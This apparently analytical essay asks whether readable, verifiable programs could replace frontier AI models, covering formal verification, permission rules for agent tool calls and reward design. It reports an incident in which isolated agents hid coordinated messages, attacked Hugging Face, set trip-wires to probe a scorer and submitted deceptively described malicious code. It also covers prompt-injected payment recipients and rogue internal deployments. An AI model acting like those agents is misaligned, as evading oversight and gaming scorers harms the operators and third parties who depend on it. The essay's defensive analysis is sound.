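Verifying a decision tree takes one check per leaf, and each check involves only simple inequalities, which standard software called a solver can handle quickly. Rules without loops are also easy to check. Ten rules that each return 1 or 0 can produce at most 1,024 combinations of votes. In a common kind of neural network, each unit switches between two formulas depending on its input, so a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of formulas. Solvers can skip many of these, but they may still take far longer than they would on a tree or a small set of rules.

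### Proofs about extracted policies

An agent's properties usually depend on how the world responds to its actions, so the solver also needs a model of the world. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree extracted with VIPER never loses a simplified version of Pong, in which the player only has to keep the ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. They assumed that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves at least one unit vertically at each step. The screen is 20 units high, so the ball must be back in the upper half within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. The solver searched for a starting position from which the ball doesn't return. If there is none, the ball always gets back to the upper half, and the same argument applies again from there, indefinitely.

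This search exposed the fault near the edge of the screen. The researchers repaired it with an extra question. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also fixed it, and the solver confirmed that either repair was enough. The table shows the properties the researchers checked.

| Property | Tree | Time | Limits of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the measurements don't change the action (Atari Pong) | 769 nodes | Under 3 seconds per state | Five states |
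| The paddle never misses (simplified Pong) | 31 nodes, plus the repair | Under 5 seconds | No friction, minimum ball speed |
| The pole stays above a set height | 3 nodes | 1.5 seconds | First ten steps, approximate physics |
| The pole returns to its balance point | 3 nodes, with a formula at each leaf | 3.9 seconds | Starts very close to balance, approximate physics |

For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of how the game moves, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. They could only calculate how far the measurements can change before the tree picks a different action. The same calculation took 36 to 40 seconds per state on the 7,967-node tree that DAgger needed for a perfect score. On a neural network, a specialised solver took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

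All these proofs cover the trees, not the networks they imitate, so the proofs are enough if the tree replaces the network but not if the network stays in use.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) wanted to check networks that would stay in use. The networks control simulated drones that message each other while hunting for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. They fitted a decision tree to each drone's network. With five drones, the trees were 15 questions deep, had about 1,800 internal nodes each, and matched the networks' actions 97.9% of the time. Reading one of these trees at 200 lines an hour would take 18 hours.

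The researchers translated the trees into a probabilistic model and analyzed it with PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in such a model. PRISM took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. With five drones, the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. The table shows four of the 18.

| Requirement | Limit | Model built from trees | Networks in simulation |
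|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

These results are weaker than the Pong proof, even when taken only as claims about the trees. A joint model of all the drones would have been too large, so Farooq and Iqbal checked collisions two drones at a time and used 1,000 simulated runs to estimate how the others behave. They calculate that errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points with seven drones. They conclude that the collision risk would still be well below 1%, but the possible error alone is larger than that limit.

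The link from the trees to the networks is even weaker. If a network can depart from its tree 2.1% of the time at each of 200 steps, the guarantee only limits its collision risk to 0.3% + 200 × 2.1%, or about 420%. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is useless and rely on 10,000 simulated episodes instead. The low collision rate in those tests is good evidence about the networks, but it does not verify them. Deploying the trees instead would remove this problem, though the guarantee would still depend on estimates of the other drones' behaviour.

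### Programs with loops

A tree always finishes after a known number of steps. A general program can loop any number of times, so it can have unlimited paths, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

One solution is to ban code that is hard to analyse. A coding standard from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), for programs in the C language, includes these rules:

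- Every loop that is meant to end must have a maximum number of repetitions that a checking tool can confirm.
- No function may call itself, directly or through other functions.
- A program may not request more memory while it runs, once it has finished starting up.

The standard also allows each task one endless loop for receiving and processing requests, if a comment marks it.

With these rules, a tool can replace a loop that repeats at most ten times with ten copies of its contents, which leaves a program without loops. The program may still have many paths. If each repetition can go two ways, ten repetitions give 1,024.

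Harmful behaviour in ordinary code can look like an innocent mistake, so a reviewer who distrusts the author has good reason to limit what the code can do. For example, CLIPPER's rules are Python functions, which can normally open files or connect to the internet. A spam rule needs only comparisons, arithmetic and text matching, so a simple program could reject any rule that uses anything else. It would also reject some harmless and useful rules.

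Proof-carrying code is less restrictive. The author supplies a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The recipient then runs a checker on both. Finding the proof can be hard, but checking it is mechanical, so the recipient needs to trust only the checker, much as a reader can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician. Here is a specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list, written in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose:

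```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
```

The second line requires the list not to be empty. The third requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The program can loop through the list, keeping the largest number so far in *m*. To prove it correct, the author adds an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop: *m* is at least as large as every number seen so far. The checker confirms that the invariant is true at the start and that each repetition keeps it true. The proof then covers lists of any length.

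### Can LLMs write the proofs?

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine LLMs formal specifications and had them write both a program and a proof that it met the specification. The LLMs usually had five attempts per task and were given the checker's error messages after each failure. The tasks were in Dafny, Verus (which checks Rust programs) and Lean (which mathematicians also use for proofs).

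| Language | Best single LLM | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last column, but someone using only one LLM would get the lower figures. Most of the tasks also need fewer than 100 lines of code. Dafny and Verus use solvers to fill in many steps of a proof, while Lean usually needs more of them written out, which may partly explain its lower scores. Bursuc and colleagues mainly blame the LLMs' training, which included more Lean proofs about mathematics than about code.

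LLMs have become good at completing existing Dafny proofs. DafnyBench removes hints such as invariants from working programs and tests whether an LLM can restore them. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the best score for a single LLM rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. But DafnyBench doesn't test whether an LLM can repair a faulty specification or write proofs within a large codebase, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out.

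Writing code is still much easier for LLMs than proving it correct. VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, came out in May 2026 with results for ten frontier models. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports those results as 92.18% for writing a program from a description and 13.95% for proving that a given program meets its specification. Stronger models have come out since.

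In most of these tests, the LLM receives the specification. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks, only two of which require the LLM to write it. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gave seven open-weight models only plain-language descriptions. Five produced no verified Dafny program for any of 11 problems, while the best, Gemma 4-31B, solved about half. The sample is small, but it suggests that writing the specification can be a large part of the work.

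### What the specification leaves out

The specification for `Max` is too weak, because a program that adds up all the numbers, ignoring minus signs, would satisfy it. For the list 3, 5, 2, that program would return 10, which is at least as large as every number in the list. The specification also needs to require that the result be in the list.

Such faults are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The proofs were valid, but they didn't always establish what the researchers intended.

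A specification can also omit something the user needs. *AxDafny* (2026) presents an LLM agent that produced verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. Only six of these programs passed the contest's own tests after being converted to Python. Of the rest, 44 took too long and two used too much memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The proofs did not cover speed, though the conversion to Python may have slowed the programs down.

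The repaired drug tree could fail in similar ways. Drug B might contain the same ingredient as drug A, which would be a gap in the specification. A nurse might also have forgotten to record the allergy, in which case the proof would rest on the false assumption that the flag is correct. Neither problem would show up as an error in the proof.

If the LLM writes the specification as well as the program, a person has to read the specification carefully, or the proof shows only that the program meets the LLM's own standard. Checking the specification can still be much less work than checking the program if the specification is much shorter. But for many artifacts, nobody can write a full specification. A solver could prove that a spam filter never blocks messages from a hospital's address, but not that it recognises spam, because there is no formal definition of spam. The filter's accuracy has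 to be measured with tests on labelled messages.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes this approach for advanced AI systems. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. For an AI that balances a power grid, the specification might limit the probability of a blackout.

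Supporters of plainly coded AI object that the world model would have to be very detailed and extremely accurate for the proof to give much assurance. This is a serious problem for an AI that advises millions of people, since nobody has a mathematical model of how they will react. It matters much less for software with a well-defined job. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified software on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Ammann also proposes monitoring a system while it runs, to detect when observations no longer fit the model. A controller could then hand over to a simpler backup.

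Ammann's document sets out the plans for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Dalrymple started the programme, and Ammann later succeeded him as director. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in order to build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

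ARIA has since changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled a planned project to train specialised AI for the programme, because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities. It redirected the project's £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. In 2026 the programme shifted its applications toward cybersecurity. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

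The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The projects are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for systems of this size, so they aren't yet evidence that it can. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

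Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people write and audit these, such as by showing them unusual cases that a specification would allow. For the drug tree, such a tool might show the doctor a patient who is allergic to both drugs, so that the doctor can decide whether drug B is acceptable.

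## Which safety tasks could such artifacts take over?

Regular expressions that METR's staff wrote with AI agents have already helped people investigate an AI safety incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the regular expressions sorted 1,200,597 entries from the main message board.

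The rogue agents had made this easier by starting their messages with "zz", usually followed by a keyword.

| Category | Typical start of an entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| File fragments | zzFILE | 1,048,169 |
| Information or ideas | zzREPLY, zzINFO | 37,597 |
| Questions or requests | zzASK, zzREQ | 19,327 |
| Results | zzRESULT, zzDONE | 6,753 |
| Coordination | zzHOLD, zzCLAIM | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | zzFANWATCH | 3,146 |
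| Uncategorised | n/a | 81,751 |

The patterns categorised 93% of the entries, but nearly all of those were file fragments. METR checked the fragments with a program that reassembled them and tried to decode the result. The program recovered 4,489 complete files, which is stronger evidence than a matching pattern because random text rarely decodes into a valid file.

For the other categories, METR read samples of entries that did and didn't match the patterns. It didn't have time to inspect every pattern, and since AI agents had written most of the details, it wasn't fully confident that the patterns did what it intended. It left 81,751 entries uncategorised rather than add less reliable patterns.

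The patterns worked badly when a category depended on more than an entry's wording. Some agents set "trip-wires" to send back information about the automated scorer after they had submitted their tasks. The text alone doesn't show whether a message came from a real submission or an accidental trigger, so METR expects most of the 351 matches to be false. METR used an LLM, GPT-5.6 Terra, to identify a message's project from the message and its context. But the LLM couldn't reliably tell attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so METR merged the two.

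In one case, METR's LLM analysis was too charitable to a rogue agent. The agent submitted malicious code with an innocuous description to a private Hugging Face repository, and the LLM analysing the incident didn't clearly identify it as deceptive. A second LLM then suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Kumar and colleagues present this bias as a reason to prefer regular expressions, but METR's description of its method doesn't give that reason, and METR relied on LLMs for most of its other analysis.

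### Five tests

The METR case suggests five questions to ask before giving a task to a transparent model:

1. Are the inputs structured, or at least easy to parse?
2. Does the target have a stable definition?
3. Are mistakes tolerable, or will a person catch them?
4. Is there little pressure from anyone who adapts to the rules?
5. Does someone need to justify the decisions?

If nobody needs to justify the decisions, an opaque model may do just as well. The other questions are about whether rules can do the task at all.

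METR's search for relevant transcripts shows why a clear definition matters. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains, and later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched for the message board's address followed by "zz", which produced 1,196 transcripts. METR drew 100 random messages and looked for their authors in the combined set. It found the exact action that posted 93 of them and the probable author of about six more. Searching for the address only required checking whether each transcript contained it, whereas a list of suspicious signs can leave out steps nobody thought of.

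The table shows how some candidate tasks do on the five tests.

| Task | Easy inputs | Stable target | Tolerable mistakes | Little adaptation | Need to justify | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting logs after an incident | Often | Often | Usually | Yes | Yes | METR's investigation |
| Permission checks on tool calls | Yes | For narrow tasks | If a person decides unclear cases | Partly | Yes | Hand-written rules in use, LLM-written prototypes |
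| First-pass content filtering | Partly | Partly | If something else catches misses | No | Sometimes | Hand-written rules in use, LLM-written rules tested |
| Reward functions | In simulators | Partly | In simulators | No | Yes | Tested in simulators |
| Credit, medical risk and recidivism | Yes | Partly | Only as advice | Partly | Yes | LLM-written rules tested on past records |

### Screening 70,000 messages

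Suppose an investigator has 70,000 messages, of which 700 matter. A set of rules flags 90% of those 700 and 2% of the other 69,300. The investigator then has to read 630 messages that matter and 1,386 false alarms. Less than a third of the flagged messages matter, even though the rules rarely flag one that doesn't.

The next table compares this with reading everything and with an LLM judge that catches 95% of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. All the rates are invented, and the times assume 30 seconds per message.

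| Method | Found | Missed | False alarms | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 700 | 0 | 0 | 583 hours |
| Rules | 630 | 70 | 1,386 | 17 hours |
| LLM judge | 665 | 35 | 693 | 11 hours |
| Flagged by rules or judge | 665 to 700 | 0 to 35 | 1,386 to 2,079 | 17 to 23 hours |

The first row assumes that people make no mistakes in 583 hours of reading, which is unlikely. The range in the last row depends on how often the rules and the judge make the same mistakes.

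With these numbers, the judge is better than the rules, and running it on 70,000 short messages at a tenth of a cent each would cost only $70. The case for rules is stronger if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. A judge that treats agents' claims about themselves as true might miss the 35 most deceptive messages. Rules can also miss deceptive messages, but a reader can see which words they match and work out what they would miss.

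A person who reads the flagged messages will catch the false alarms but not the misses, which are among the 67,984 messages the rules leave unflagged. Only about one in 971 of those messages matters, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain no misses about 36% of the time. Sampling 3,000 messages would reduce that chance to 5%, but reading them would take 25 hours, longer than reading everything the rules flagged.

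Rules that work on a log of past messages may fail in a live filter, because people can change what they write to get around them. If a spam rule looks for "free prize", a spammer can write "fr3e prize". If the operator rewrites the rules every week and spammers need two days to get around them, the filter works well for only two days in seven. That may be acceptable for a first filter that takes little compute and has a stronger one behind it, but not for the only barrier against something dangerous.

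### Checking what an agent may do

A tool call is an agent's request to run a function, such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. It is easy to parse because the function and its arguments are already separate. A simple permission rule might look like this:

```
def decide(call, task):
    if call.tool != "send_money": return "deny"
    if call.recipient != task.recipient: return "deny"
    if call.amount > task.amount: return "ask the user"
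    return "allow"
```

Attackers will try to get around this rule, but they can't do it by rewording a message. The rule lists what is allowed, so it rejects a stranger's account number however persuasive the email is. Rewording can work against spam rules, which list what is forbidden and can miss a new spelling.

System administrators have long written rules of this kind by hand, for example in SELinux, which restricts what programs on a Linux computer may do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that this is harder for AI agents because there is no developer to write the policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. An LLM could write the rules instead.

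The LLM then needs protection from manipulation. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate LLM call writes the rules before the agent starts work. It receives the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails or web pages that the agent will read. The rules can require an argument to come from a particular field in the result of a particular earlier tool call, and an ordinary program checks each call against them. *AgentCap* (2026) also checks where arguments come from, so a policy can permit a payment the user requested but reject a recipient planted in a document.

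Suppose the user says, "Pay the invoice in my inbox." The recipient now has to come from an email. A rule can confirm that the account number came from the invoice, but not that the invoice is genuine. *Agentao* (2026) allows for unclear cases by letting its rules return "ask" as well as "allow" or "deny". It also runs its strictest safety checks first, so a broad permission can't override them.

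*Progent* (2025) has an LLM set permissions for each request and revise them as results come in. This helps if the agent learns halfway through a task whom it needs to contact. But the LLM that revises the permissions also reads the results, so an attacker might be able to influence it with text planted there.

Rules written for each request also get less human review. Someone who gives an agent 50 tasks a day probably won't read 50 policies. Still, a program applies the rules consistently, and an investigator can read them after something goes wrong. But the rules need testing on both calls they should allow and calls they should refuse, since even the move checkers that AutoHarness wrote for simple games let some illegal moves through.

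### Reward functions as code

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward function to score its behaviour. If the reward function is a short program, people can read what the training encourages. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write such programs for simulated robots:

1. Give GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the available measurements.
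2. Prompt it for 16 reward functions.
3. Train a policy with each one, and score the policies on a separate measure of success.
4. Show GPT-4 the best reward function and how each of its parts changed during training, then prompt for 16 new versions.
5. Repeat for five rounds, and run the whole search five times.

This adds up to 400 training runs per task. According to the paper's abstract, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because the results section reports that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, which is also 83%. The average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale. Expert rewards are an imperfect standard, though. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said the rewards they designed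 were suboptimal.

One of Eureka's published examples shows what a reader can find. The reward is for turning an object to a target position with a robot hand, and a revised version subtracts 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty". When the object's speed is above 0.5, the penalty is

*e*^(−5(speed − 0.5))

and otherwise it is zero. At a speed of 0.6, this costs the policy 0.12 points. At 1.5, it costs only 0.001. The penalty therefore falls as the object spins faster, which is the opposite of what its name suggests. Eureka selects rewards by how well the trained policies perform, so it can keep a faulty term that doesn't hurt performance much.

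*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a similar risk. An LLM that designs a reward for lifting a pot might include the pot's upward speed, a sensible-sounding term that could teach the robot to jerk the pot upward instead of raising it steadily.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the attempts as a tree, so the LLM can return to an earlier branch or combine ideas from several. The paper reports better results than Eureka's approach on 17 simulated control tasks, but the method still trains a new policy for every reward it tries. *R^2E* (2026) keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards because a revision can be worse than the version it replaces.

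These systems are tested in simulators, where the program has exact measurements such as fingertip positions. A reward for honest answers would be much harder to write because no variable records whether an answer is honest. The pressure to exploit mistakes is also unusually strong because reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour earns the highest reward. A policy can find a fault in the code over many training steps, even without an attacker.

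The trained policy is usually a neural network, so someone who reads the reward knows what the training encouraged but not what the network learned. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an LLM instead rewrites a robot's controller code after each trial. This needs much less computation and keeps the controller readable, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

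### Decisions about people

People most need to justify decisions about credit, medical risk and recidivism. The inputs for these tasks usually come in tables, where transparent models lose little accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on all three kinds of decision. Its rules predicted whether clients would repay a home-secured loan within two years, whether patients would have a stroke, and whether defendants would reoffend. But CLIPPER got more than a fifth of cases wrong on average across the collection of datasets these tests came from. The researchers warn that accuracy on a benchmark doesn't make rules suitable for decisions about individuals, even if they are readable.

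Recidivism is particularly hard to define as a prediction target. A dataset can record whether police arrested someone again, but not every crime leads to an arrest. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who behave the same way but live in different neighbourhoods may get different labels. Reading the rules can reveal that they use age or past convictions, but it can't correct the labels. The inputs for CLIPPER's recidivism rules also included demographic facts, some of which a court might not be allowed to use.

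People adapt to these rules too, although not always in harmful ways. If a lender publishes a rule that penalises high debt, it helps applicants who want to improve their score by either route. One might pay off some debt, which actually lowers the risk, and another might move the debt somewhere the credit report doesn't show.

### Tasks that need more than rules

Judging intent in open conversation fails several of the tests. A parent and a poisoner might use the same words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A rule can detect the topic, but what distinguishes the two people may be something one of them wrote an hour earlier or never wrote. People who want to hide their intentions can also rephrase the question. An LLM may not judge intent well either. METR's analysts had both the malicious code and its misleading description, and still played down the deception.

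Rules learned from past papers are least useful for assessing novel research, because they describe what good work used to look like. They can check parts of a paper, such as whether the percentages in a table add up or the published code reproduces its main figure. But we have no definition of an important result, or of an experiment that actually tests its claim, that is precise enough to put in a short program.

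A hybrid uses rules only for the easy cases and passes the rest to an LLM, as RuleChef can optionally do with queries that match no rule. Suppose rules sort the 70,000 messages into 60,000 that are clearly harmless, 1,000 that clearly matter and 9,000 that are uncertain. An LLM then reads only the 9,000 uncertain ones and can spend more time on the context of each. A person can read the 1,000 that clearly matter and anything the LLM flags.

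The rules still determine which text reaches the LLM, so the most serious mistake is wrongly sorting text into the "harmless" pile. METR's file fragments show how this could happen. The patterns identified the fragments as parts of files, but METR ran or inspected only a small share of the 4,489 files it decoded. The patterns for questions, results and coordination would therefore have missed a message inside a compressed file.

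A hybrid is also transparent only for the decisions that its rules make. If the rules handle 87% of the messages but the LLM handles nearly all the ones that matter, most of the important judgements are still opaque. For permission checks, the uncertain cases could go to a person instead, especially when an action can't be undone. For large logs, the operator could also send the LLM a random 1% of the messages that the rules marked harmless. In the example above, that adds only 600 messages, and the LLM might find kinds of message that the rules were not designed to catch.

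## Would replacing frontier models with these artifacts lower catastrophic risk?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. People worry that they could contribute to catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of a country's infrastructure, or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Replacing a frontier model with an artifact lowers that risk only if the artifact displaces a dangerous use of the model.

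Suppose a bank lets an LLM agent move money between accounts. Adding a transparent spam filter improves the bank's spam filtering, but the agent is still running and is as dangerous as before. The bank removes that danger if it has a short program make the transfers instead and switches the agent off.

Counting how many LLM calls an artifact replaces can therefore mislead. The table shows invented numbers for a company's monthly use of a frontier model.

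| Use | Runs | Chance of a serious incident per run | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages | 990,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 |
| Agents that run code online | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |

If rules took over all the sorting, they would replace 99% of the runs but remove only about 1% of the risk. Spending the savings on 100 more agent runs a month would cancel that reduction.

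An artifact can also help by restricting a model that stays in use, as permission checks on tool calls do. This containment works only as long as the model can't get around the restriction.

### Where substitution could act

| Stage | What could go wrong | What an artifact could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model breaks out of its environment, or someone steals it | Sometimes the reward function, but not the model |
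| Testing | The model attacks systems outside the test | Very little, because the aim is to measure the model |
| Internal use | Agents act without permission inside the company that built them | Routine jobs such as sorting logs |
| Public deployment | A user gets help with an attack, or many organisations rely on the same bad advice | Narrow services with clear inputs and outputs |

The effect also depends on the kind of risk. Replacing models would substantially reduce misuse only if developers also restricted access to the general model. If a hospital replaces its LLM chatbot with a simple appointment program, a user can't get the program to explain how to make a nerve agent, but can still try another chatbot that runs on the same model.

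Accidents are easier to reduce this way. Replacing an LLM that gives drug advice removes that LLM's mistakes, though the new program may make its own. Replacing an agent that has broad permissions with a fixed program makes loss of control less likely. Replacing an LLM that could only return "spam" or "not spam" reduces that risk much less.

### The case for narrow, readable services

Segerie and Gédéon propose that the most powerful models shouldn't act in the outside world at all. Their plan, constructability, works roughly like this:

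1. A laboratory keeps a strong coding model in a "box", an environment meant to stop it from reaching anything outside.
2. The model receives a description of a fault or a missing feature and returns a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code.
3. People and LLMs review the change, and the laboratory tests the program, partly in simulations.
4. The laboratory deploys only the reviewed program, which doesn't keep learning afterward.

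They compare the coding model to a translator that turns requests into code instead of French into English. It would program about as well as a very good human, but not the best, and at a much larger scale. They admit that even this is "kind of dangerous".

The deployed programs would be narrow. A household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Segerie and Gédéon contrast this with Voyager, an LLM agent that writes new functions for itself while it plays Minecraft. They would instead have people check the whole library of functions before the agent starts and delete skills such as "Combat humans".

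They expect readable code to make backdoors and unwanted goals easier to spot, and its version history to show which change introduced a fault. They also want very thorough testing, like that of SQLite, a widely used database program that they say has 590 lines of tests for every line of code.

Constructability draws on Comprehensive AI Services, an older idea from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued that very advanced AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. People want AI to do particular things, such as translate a document or design a spacecraft, and no single task requires every ability. If AI can also automate the development of new services, a growing collection of specialised systems could eventually do anything people ask for. Drexler concluded that people would then have little practical reason to build a general agent that modifies itself.

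Drexler's services can be opaque. He thought it unwise to expect future AI systems to be fully transparent. He proposed controlling them from outside by limiting the information they receive, the computing power they use and the other services they can call. For example, a system that organises food production might reasonably call a service for food delivery. If it called one for making neurotoxins, an operator could notice without understanding the system's internals.

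The two proposals raise the question of whether narrowness or readability lowers the risk more. A readable program could be very dangerous if it could make plans, write new code and run it on other people's computers, whereas a small opaque network that only reads handwritten postcodes would not be able to take control of anything. Segerie and Gédéon also warn that a powerful autonomous agent might replace humans whether it was "white box or black box".

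For loss of control, then, narrowness probably matters more than readability, though readability helps people confirm that a program is narrow. Checking this has become more useful since 2019, when Drexler expected abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent". A translation service today may run on a general LLM that can also write software, and a limited interface hides that ability from users without removing it from the model.

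### The conditions

Constructability depends on a multinational agreement to keep all powerful AI systems boxed inside laboratories. Segerie and Gédéon call this "very unstable" and say the world doesn't seem to be heading toward it, but they reply that coordination would be necessary even without their plan. In 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which suggests that this condition is still far from being met.

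If countries reached such an agreement, the agreement itself would prevent most dangerous public uses. The artifacts could make the agreement easier to keep, because countries could still get useful software from the boxed models. That might be their most important contribution, but nobody has tested whether it would change what governments accept.

The plan also needs a way to contain an untrusted powerful model before it can produce the programs that are supposed to replace it. Segerie and Gédéon would rely on AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

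They also set aside "deep deception", which usually means deception that arises from how a capable system's parts work together, with no single part designed to deceive. Line-by-line review could miss this, because every line might look harmless. The only way they know to rule it out in a general superhuman system is formal proof inside a giant simulation. They think people probably overestimate the problem, but they call ignoring it a working hypothesis, and that assumption is much safer for a spam filter than for a program that can run a company.

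Large programs would also be hard to review. Segerie and Gédéon argue that human-level competence might fit into code, estimating that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about ten million concepts. At ten lines each, that makes 100 million lines, which they say is about the size of macOS. At 200 lines an hour, reading it once would take 500,000 hours, or 250 people working full time for a year. They expect AI to help with the review, but then people would again have to trust an opaque model.

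They call their own feasibility argument "very reasonable" and their safety argument "a bit weaker". That seems right for narrow services. The safety argument is weaker still for general systems, because they need the strongest generator and the most review.

### The generator still has to run

Someone still has to train, test and run the model that writes the artifacts, but this matters little for small artifacts because that model doesn't have to be a frontier model. CLIPPER, for example, worked about as well with a small open-weight LLM. However, a small model that can write a spam filter could probably have filtered the spam itself. The frontier model was already optional for that job, so replacing it doesn't make anyone much safer.

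More ambitious artifacts need a stronger model to build them, so replacing frontier models with artifacts moves some of the risk from the public into the laboratory. That could be an improvement, since one well-guarded model may be safer than millions of copies with different users and permissions. But it could be worse if the laboratory gives that model weaker safeguards than a public product would have.

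Coding is also the use of frontier models that constructability can least replace, because the plan depends on models writing code. Segerie and Gédéon cite an estimate that the developer of a model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed. Laboratories that used even a small part of that capacity to write plain programs would be running coding agents on an enormous scale.

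Frontier models are similarly hard to replace in open-ended research. A fixed program can run an experiment that someone has already specified, but much of the work is deciding what to try after the experiment fails. Drexler argues, however, that specialised tools could automate research without a general agent. He also thought that basic research could run quickly with little human supervision, because its outputs "need not directly affect the world".

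Internal agents already pose some risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

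This was a pilot in which the companies could redact private information and withdraw without the public knowing, though they had no right to approve the final report. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its conclusion is still better evidence about internal use than anyone could get by studying public products. Replacing customer-service chatbots with code would not affect these agents.

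### Competition

Market pressure encourages companies to replace frontier models with artifacts mainly in jobs where the model had little freedom to cause harm. Rules such as RuleChef's run far faster than an LLM, so a company with a simple, high-volume task may switch just to save money. It will hesitate if the readable program is less accurate, and for research or complicated coding there may be no such program.

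Drexler was more hopeful about high-stakes decisions. He accepted that the need for fast reactions could push people to give AI tactical control in markets and on battlefields. But he argued that speed matters less in strategic decisions and people can evaluate the AI's advice, so they have little incentive to give up control. This is plausible for decisions such as whether to go to war, but less convincing for AI research, where a company that lets agents work all night without approval may get results before a more careful competitor.

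Drexler also titled one of his sections "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed". If he was right, laboratories won't keep their strongest models internal without something like the agreement that Segerie and Gédéon want.

### Readable programs can still be dangerous

Segerie and Gédéon accept that if the code of a powerful system leaked, bad actors could use it however transparent it was. They also mention that plain code might sometimes run extremely fast. A compact program that runs on a laptop would be easier to steal and harder to recall than a model that needs a data centre.

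Drexler wrote that the AI services he proposed "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling general agents. Advanced services could help people build those agents, and he thought someone probably would unless others actively prevented it. Services could also help criminals, or please users while harming them.

Narrow services can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one program finds security flaws, another writes code to exploit them, and a third sends files across the internet. A reviewer might approve each for a legitimate purpose, but together they could spread an attack. Reviewers therefore have to check which programs can call one another, as well as what each does alone.

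### What the Hugging Face breach suggests

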